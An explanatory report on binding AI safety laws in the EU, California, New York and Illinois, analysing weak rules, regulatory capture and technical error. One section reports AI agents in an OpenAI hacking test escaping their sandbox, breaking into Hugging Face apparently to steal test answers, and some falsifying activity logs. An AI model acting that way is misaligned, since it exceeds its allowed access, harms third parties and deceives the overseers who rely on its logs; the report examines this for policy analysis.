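# Weakness, regulatory capture and technical error in binding AI safety rules

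## What are binding AI safety rules, and in what ways can they be defective?

A binding AI safety rule is a legal duty, enforceable by a public authority, meant to prevent serious harm from AI. It differs from a voluntary commitment, which a company can abandon when it likes. At first, the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) mostly regulated themselves by publishing safety policies and promising to follow them. Binding rules began to replace that arrangement in August 2025, first in the European Union and then in California. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027.

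Safety frameworks and incident reports recur in these laws. A safety framework is a developer's written account of which severe risks it tests for, which capabilities would make a model dangerous, what safeguards would then apply, and who decides on release. An incident report is a notice to the authorities that something has gone wrong, for instance that a model escaped its developer's control and someone was hurt.

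### The four laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers far more than frontier models. Its chapter on general-purpose models puts some duties on every provider. The law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists these as technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Under *Article 55*, providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that stems from the most powerful capabilities, must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Under Article 113, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and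 the provision on fines since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's notice *EU AI Act* (2025) puts enforcement later, at August 2027, for models already on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but, as the law firm Steptoe points out, did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

California's law is SB 53, in full the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework and review it yearly. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the statute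 defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts life in imminent danger. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law applies from 1 January 2026.

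New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word. It sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the office's running costs. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains no audit duty. Secondary accounts are unreliable on these points. For example, *From Transparency to Oversight*, on the legal-news site JD Supra, gives the date as 1 July 2027 and lists audit obligations.

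The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A safety framework becomes mandatory only on 1 January 2028, as does the law's most distinctive feature, a yearly audit of the developer by an outside body. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York. The duty to publish a report with each new model has no start date of its own, but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 1 January 2027 as the Act's general start date. So for a year large developers must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California and New York will both require one by then, so the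 gap probably matters little.

### Three defects

A rule is weak if it requires little beyond what companies would do anyway, or if they can ignore it with few consequences. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry influences a rule or regulator to serve the industry against the public interest. A technical error is a false or outdated assumption about how AI works, built into a rule's definitions, measures or requirements. Any of these defects can occur alone, though critics of a law often allege all three together. Weakness concerns a rule's effects, capture concerns its origin and whom it serves, and technical error concerns whether its assumptions are true.

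A rule can be weak without being captured, and SB 53 may be an example. The legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice, so requiring them will not change much at those companies. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Yet legislators can choose a light touch because they are unsure of the risks, or because a stricter bill has just failed, without any company having shaped the text for its own benefit. SB 53 still has some effect. It covers developers that, according to the same findings, were not publishing enough, and it stops the leading companies from quietly dropping their frameworks when competition gets fierce.

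Capture can also produce a strict rule. For example, a law might require every developer, whatever its size, to keep a permanent staff of two hundred safety testers. If the largest companies already had that many, the law would drive out start-ups that did not. It would change conduct a great deal and might prevent some harm, but it would mainly benefit the incumbents who had lobbied for it. The three state laws partly guard against this by exempting developers below a revenue threshold from the most expensive duties. Large companies could still use their influence to get their own duties weakened, which is the opposite form of capture.

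Technical error can also occur without bad intent. Well-meaning legislators might attach every duty to a model's public release because they wrongly assume that an unreleased model can't hurt anyone. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a company can give it extensive powers in-house. The state laws avoid this mistake by covering internal use. A later section considers the harder question of whether their threshold of 10²⁶ operations rests on a sounder assumption.

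None of these defects implies another, though in practice they may well occur together. A mistaken definition can exclude the most dangerous models, which makes the rule weak. A regulator that depends on the industry for facts and analysis, or receives more than it can process, is open to information capture and may write the industry's errors into the rule. Distinguishing the defects is still useful because they need different remedies. Higher fines might fix a weak rule, but they would only put more pressure on companies to comply with a mistaken one.

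### From statute to enforcement

Any of these defects can arise after a law passes, because a rule keeps gaining content for years and each stage can introduce a defect.

A rule can first go wrong in the wording of the statute, which may be over-inclusive, covering models or conduct that pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing ones that pose much. Under the reporting duties in all three states, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that in effect are the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a criminal group copied a frontier model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft on that ground alone. California's legislators used a broader definition in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers, which also counts damage to or loss of property. The narrower wording may be a deliberate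 concession or a slip, and the text alone doesn't show which. On over-inclusion, the European Union's legislators conceded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that the original definition of a "safety component" was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

Agencies then fill in detail. New York's office may adopt regulations and consider extra reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and yearly after that, whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers, but the legislature decides. The European Commission can change certain parts of an EU law by delegated act, without a new legislative procedure. Powers like these let officials fix technical errors quickly. They also move decisions into proceedings that few people outside the industry follow, so a company that lost the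 argument in the legislature can try again.

All three states let a developer meet some duties by following a federal rule that a state office has designated as equivalent. If the office accepts a weaker federal rule, it reduces the state duty without a legislative vote. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole Act, but the federal rule must then also require comparable independent audits.

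Codes and technical standards come next, and in Europe they determine much of what the law requires in practice. *Article 55* requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. Providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard requested by the Commission. Complying with that standard then creates a presumption that the provider has met the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither route must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. So if company experts dominate the drafting, or if the drafters choose a test that newer models can defeat, the defect gains legal force even though the statute is sound.

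Delay can also do damage, even without regulatory capture or a misunderstanding of AI. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the standards were late, and the law firm Cooley describes real uncertainty about how companies could demonstrate conformity. The EU's legislators acknowledged that the delay, along with slow preparations in the member states, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, and until those dates the rules bind no one.

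At the compliance stage, the company supplies much of the rules' content. The state laws list the topics that a safety framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but let the developer set those thresholds. Because the laws make it a violation to depart from the framework, developers have an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe and justify the redactions.

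Other information never becomes public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal through which developers confidentially submit incident reports and summaries of internal risk. There are good reasons for this confidentiality, but outsiders will see only anonymised totals and will struggle to tell whether a year with few reported incidents was safe or under-reported.

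Finally, a strong statute can be weak in practice if it is poorly enforced. In the three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties, and that office may lack technical staff or have other priorities. Capture can also happen at this stage, without any change to the text, if the officials who read the reports come to share the companies' point of view. In the EU, the July 2026 amendments concentrated supervision. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This should help the office build expertise, but it also gives the largest companies a single regulator to try to influence.

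### When a law drops its audit duty

The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the third-party audits found in earlier drafts, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The omission could be a weakness in the law, a result of regulatory capture, or a sensible decision.

It is weakness if the audits would have changed what companies do, either by finding breaches that the attorney general would otherwise miss or by making developers more careful because they expected an audit. It is not obvious that audits would do either. Under the Illinois Act, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, not whether its models are safe, and an audit against a vague framework will tend to find compliance. The answer also depends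 heavily on which other safeguards remain. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require fuller reports, although a company's report on itself is a poor substitute for an audit by an outsider with access to its files.

The removal counts as capture only if two further things are true. Companies or their lobbyists must have caused it, so that the clause would have survived without their effort, and it must have gone against the public interest, which means that the audits were worth their cost. The companies' gain doesn't prove capture, because deleting any duty saves the regulated industry money. An innocent explanation must also be ruled out. The JD Supra article, which contains errors, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul presented the amendments as a way to bring New York closer to SB 53, which has no audit duty. That could explain the omission, but only if the audit clause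 was still in the bill when the governor's negotiations began. Dated drafts would show whether it was. Even then, it would be necessary to find out who had pressed for alignment, and why.

Removing the audit duty was sensible if it could not have worked. Perhaps too few people outside the companies know how to audit a frontier developer, or those who do depend on the same companies for their income, or no accepted standard exists to audit against. An audit would then produce an expensive certificate that reassures the public without good reason. Illinois legislators evidently took such problems seriously, since their Act requires competent auditors with no financial interest in the developer and delays the first audits until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies the audit duty as where Illinois goes beyond the other two states.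 The Illinois Act weakens this defence of New York's decision, because New York could have postponed the duty instead of deleting it. The defence may still be right, since nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law.

More than one of these explanations may be true at once. Companies sometimes lobby hard against a clause that would in fact have failed. Legislators might also have dropped the audits because they mistakenly believed that no outsider can usefully test a frontier model, in which case a technical error would have caused the weakness.

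Better evidence should arrive from 2028. Developers in Illinois will have to publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, while California and New York will regulate the same companies without requiring audits. New York's omission of an audit requirement will look like a real weakness if the reports reveal breaches that those two states had missed, but it will look prudent if developers cannot find qualified auditors or the reports turn out to be boilerplate.

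## When is a safety rule too weak to change what companies do?

A safety rule can be weak because it lets each company write the safety framework that it must then obey. The state laws do this, so what an audit in Illinois can find will depend on what the developer has promised. A rule can also be weak because it makes a company publish its plans without making it act safely, leaves nobody outside the company to check, sets fines too small to matter, or relies on an agency with too few staff. California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws already in force, has most of these problems to some degree.

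### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

SB 53 turns a voluntary plan into a legal duty. Under the statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. Failing to do so breaks the law, even if nobody is harmed. A materially false or misleading statement about its compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The attorney general can therefore bring a case by showing that the company left out a safeguard it promised, without proving that the model was dangerous.

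This gives the state something to enforce without requiring it to settle hard technical questions itself. But a company need only describe how it "approaches" each of ten listed topics, and the statute sets no minimum standard for the approach. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent", but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance and demonstrated capabilities.

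Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A company might replace a promise to pause training when a model passes some test with a promise to consider appropriate measures. It can also weaken a promise after making it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change, and the statute doesn't require the justification to be good. So a developer that finds a promise too burdensome is usually better off amending it than breaking it. Raising the fine would not fix this and might make it worse, because a bigger fine makes a precise promise riskier to give. The problem affects the EU's Article 55 less, because a provider must mitigate systemic risks whatever it has promised in its own documents.

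Some evidence suggests that companies are promising less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Fear of liability would explain this, but so would competition, since a company in a close race would regret having promised to pause. The finding doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

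The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 depended on the wording of the company's safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive way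 to measure this kind of independence, so it relied on proxy tests and the opinion of its own experts. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant. But if a company can decide what its framework means on the day it releases a model, the framework does little to bind it. Courts could correct this by reading ambiguous promises against the company that drafted them, so that vague wording no longer protects it, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

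### A reporting duty that missed a break-in

SB 53 sets no level of risk that a model must stay below, so even a company that follows a precise framework exactly may not be safe. A developer can release a model that worries it, provided that its framework allows the release and it publishes an honest summary. The law's effect therefore depends largely on whether it makes companies disclose the information that matters.

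In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The research nonprofit METR found that about 700 AI agents joined the attack and that some falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI later voluntarily disclosed its part.

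SB 53 did not require a report to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, and the statute counts financial damage only above $1 billion. One category of critical safety incident requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes that exception to cover OpenAI's test, but this is disputable because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not the falsifying of logs. The state could still be right, since the deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Under either reading, the developer is the first to decide whether to report.

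In reply to criticism, the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is partly reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. But the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that motivated the law, and this incident involved both. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. A rule meant to give early warning is much less useful if it applies only after harm has occurred.

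An outside check might have made up for the narrow definition, but SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third parties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, found that in July 2025 the bill's drafters added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, did investigate the hack, but on OpenAI's terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

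### What a fine has to outweigh

Suppose that a company looks only at cost. It will comply with a duty when

C < p × F + R

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the authorities detect a breach and penalise it, F is the fine, and R is the business that the company expects to lose through damage to its reputation. A law can fail because F is small, because p is small, or because the public never finds out and R is close to zero.

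SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with no higher tier for repeat offenders. A late amendment cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes this and several other changes to industry lobbying. The penalties announced when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage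 applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

To compare these, suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, which is the right order of magnitude for a leading company in 2026. Finishing a promised safeguard would delay a release and cost it $10 million. The last column below shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for breaking the promise to be unprofitable, ignoring any damage to the company's reputation.

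| Rule | Maximum fine for one violation | Time to earn that much | Chance of the fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 10½ minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 53 before the late amendment | $10 million | 1¾ hours | 100% |
| SB 1047, first violation, for a model with $1 billion of computing | $100 million | 17½ hours | 10% |
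| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 0.7% |

On these assumptions, the EU's fine would deter even if the Commission caught and fully punished only one breach in 150. California's fine is too small to deter even if the attorney general caught every breach, and restoring the $10 million maximum would barely have helped. The EU figure probably overstates the deterrent, though, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. The Commission has also had the power to fine these providers for only four months, so there is hardly any record to indicate how severe it will be.

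The California figure may be too harsh on the law for a different reason. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. If a court treated each neglected safeguard, or each model released without it, as a separate violation, the total fine could rise quickly. Many of the duties also cost very little to meet. A company that already has a framework can publish it for almost nothing, so even a modest fine should be enough to make it do so. The fine is too small mainly when keeping a promise turns out to be expensive, which is also when safety is most likely to suffer.

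Developers below the $500 million revenue line must report critical safety incidents, but the statute's penalty clause covers only large developers. A small company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that clause.

In California, then, most of the incentive to comply has to come from reputation. That incentive can be strong, since customers, investors and employees may all care whether a developer keeps its word, and most companies don't look only at cost. But a developer's reputation suffers only if people find out that it broke its word. Whistleblowers make that more likely, and SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The late amendments removed contractors from that protection, which lowers both p and R.

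### When a company decides whether the law applies

New York City has longer experience with a disclosure law that leaves key judgments to the companies it regulates. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results, and tell candidates about the tool. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other considerations, including human judgment. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would have to comply. Outsiders can't tell which one, because that depends on how each company makes decisions internally.

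For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

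These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, so the law did change some behaviour. The study was also limited because its sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices sent only after someone applies.

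The published audits looked suspiciously good. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below that threshold. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but a published report of bias could help someone sue under other laws. For some employers, the legal risk of complying may well have exceeded the fine for not complying, which was up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

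The chance of a fine was low as well. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, waited for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the department's work that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real, the department was catching about one in seventeen even among companies it had examined, which would reduce a maximum yearly fine of $547,500 to an expected cost of around $32,000.

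Skill and procedure were part of the problem. The department didn't use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though it had access to both. It has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. If violations of Local Law 144 become easier to find over the next few years while the law's text stays the same, that would be good evidence that staffing was a large part of the problem.

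The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect, because training computation and revenue are harder to dispute than how much weight a manager gives to a score, and only a handful of companies are large enough for the strictest duties. A leading developer could hardly deny that SB 53 applies to it. But it still has discretion later, when it decides whether a model has reached the point at which a safeguard is due or whether an incident is serious enough to report. Outsiders then face much the same difficulty as the students did, since a developer that reports nothing may have had no incident or may have decided that the incident fell outside the definition.

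California is adding staff too. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in February 2026 that his office was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and he has since opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. That investigation may not depend on SB 53. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI accepted binding security commitments in 2025 in return for approval of its restructuring, and that Bonta is also monitoring the industry's compliance with consumer protection, privacy and data security law. Those commitments and older laws may give the state more leverage over OpenAI than SB 53, the statute written for that purpose.

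### The case for starting light

Defenders of SB 53 accept many of these facts but draw a different conclusion. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma and present SB 53 as a way out of it. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The state gains the power to check their claims and learns enough to write better rules later. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

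The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives this argument some support. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. OpenAI then had to answer a claim that it had broken the law, whereas before 2026 it would have been accused only of hypocrisy. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also values the regular summaries of internal risk that the state receives, as part of a continuous feedback loop. To write a stricter law, legislators would have had to guess in 2025 which safeguards would still make sense a year later.

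The claim that light rules build knowledge for later ones has held up less well so far. The most informative event of SB 53's first year was the Hugging Face hack, and the public learned about it from the victim and from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure rather than from a report the law required. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents and must build its capacity for evaluation. Because the law's main purpose is to gather evidence, these are large omissions.

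One difficulty for SB 53's critics is that the stricter alternative might never have become law. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and it would at least have introduced annual outside audits and much larger fines. But Newsom vetoed it, so in 2025 the realistic choice may have been between SB 53 and no law. That doesn't settle whether SB 53 was better than no law, since a weak rule can sometimes do harm. After their own models escaped, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened, so improving the law should now be politically easier.

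## What is regulatory capture, and which way would it push AI safety rules?

OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53 may reflect a sincere change of mind. A cynic could suspect regulatory capture for either of two reasons. OpenAI may now be large enough to profit from strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or it may plan to praise a stronger law in public while lobbying privately to make it ineffective. Capture would produce a strict law in the first case and a weak one in the second.

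### Few winners and many losers

The modern theory began with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation by giving politicians votes and money, whereas economists had often treated it as something the public demands to correct a failing market. Industries want regulation because the state can do things no company can do alone, such as barring new competitors. One of his examples was the limits American states set on truck weights in the 1930s. The limits were supposedly there to protect the roads, but they tended to be looser where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

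In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies this theory to technology companies. He argues that they tend to get their way because each company has a large stake in a new law, while each voter has a tiny one.

Suppose four AI companies have 100 million subscribers between them. A proposed licensing rule would keep out new competitors and let the companies charge each subscriber $6 a year more, or $600 million in total. The companies would keep $500 million of this, $125 million each, and spend the other $100 million on paperwork, so the country would be worse off. But if one company can raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points with $10 million of lobbying, its expected gain is $12.5 million in the first year alone, so it should lobby even if the other three do nothing. A subscriber who spends an hour writing to a legislator is protecting only $6 a year, and one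 letter hardly changes the odds.

A safety rule might instead cost the same four companies $500 million a year and spare the public $600 million of expected harm. The stakes are again $125 million for each company and $6 for each member of the public, so each company has just as good a reason to spend $10 million to defeat the rule. The argument therefore explains why an industry often wins, but not whether it wins by making rules stricter or looser.

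Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory in 1976, added that opposition depends on how much each loser stands to lose. This gives some reason to expect looser rules, because a barrier to entry hurts start-ups, their investors and rival developers, who are few, well informed and able to fight back, while a loosened safety rule mostly hurts people who don't yet know they will be victims.

### What the regulator knows, and whom it admires

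Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), explained why a regulator might go along with the industry. Their model concerns how much a regulated company may earn, but it also applies to safety. Suppose a legislature wants to require a safeguard only if it is cheap, but the company alone knows the cost. The legislature sets up an agency, which sometimes discovers that the safeguard is cheap and sometimes discovers nothing. The agency can hide a discovery but can't invent one.

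The company loses its lenient rule if the agency reports that the safeguard is cheap. But if the agency keeps quiet, the legislature can't tell whether it is hiding something or has nothing to report. The company will therefore pay up to the value of the lenient rule for the agency's silence, perhaps by offering officials good jobs later. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for its discoveries, or by writing a blunter rule that depends less on the hidden fact and so leaves the company less to protect.

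In this model, an industry has the most power when it gains from the legislature's ignorance. This also suggests that capture would loosen AI rules. A developer that wants lenient rules has to keep officials from learning how dangerous its models are or how cheaply it could make them safer, and outsiders would struggle to find this out. It would be harder to get needlessly strict rules by hiding evidence that models are safe, because the developer's rivals would be eager to supply that evidence.

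Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with information. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this information capture in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts may strike the rule down if the agency ignores an important comment. Since nothing limits how much anyone can submit, a rich company can send officials so much technical material that poorer groups give up trying to keep pace.

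*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this idea on 2,664 substantial comments about AI sent to American federal agencies. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The paper therefore finds little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But businesses filed more of these comments than any other type of commenter, and trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Some of the industry's evidence may therefore reach agencies through trade associations. Counting citations also misses whatever companies tell officials in private or leave out.

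Officials may also favour an industry without anyone bribing or misleading them. James Kwak, who studied the regulation of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, called this cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, know socially, or admire for their wealth or brilliance. An official who hopes to be taken seriously by famous AI researchers may find their objections to a rule more convincing than the same objections from a stranger.

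Capture also comes in degrees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with a completely new one. They call it weak if industry influence has reduced a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than without it. Weak capture is different from a weak rule. Suppose a safety rule would have brought a net benefit of $100 million. If lobbying cuts the benefit to $30 million, that is weak capture. If lobbying leaves only useless paperwork that costs $20 million, it is strong. Carpenter also calls industry pressure that weakens or removes rules "corrosive capture", as distinct from the barriers to entry that Stigler studied.

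### What policy experts feared

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how AI companies were influencing American policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

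They asked each interviewee what AI regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted, then showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Six channels came up most often.

| Channel | An example | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling policymakers that regulation would hand victory to China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
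| Academic capture | Funding university laboratories that need the companies' computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data while publicising beneficial uses | 9 |
| Status | Persuading officials that only people who build AI understand it | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what their outlets publish | 7 |

Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the tactic that worried Wagner, which fits what Tran and colleagues found later.

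Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties on the businesses using a model instead of its developer, and industry self-regulation. Some also worried that officials would enforce the rules laxly, or that a law would favour one public goal too heavily over others.

Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation to affect competition, and two of them were sceptical. One, an economist, thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers had no reason to seek regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That has since changed for the leading developers, so the study may understate the motive to exclude rivals today. A former congressional staffer said that a large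 company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up.

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. The study records informed opinion and does not measure influence. None of the four laws was yet in force, and the researchers' table may have prompted interviewees to mention channels they would otherwise have forgotten. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest is, naming 14 different goals for regulation, and someone who cares most about innovation will see capture in different places from someone who cares most about preventing harm.

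### The case that large developers want strict rules

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how a rule can serve both morality and profit. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had money to offer. The Baptists could be sincere, and the two groups never had to meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists, which would make large AI developers the bootleggers.

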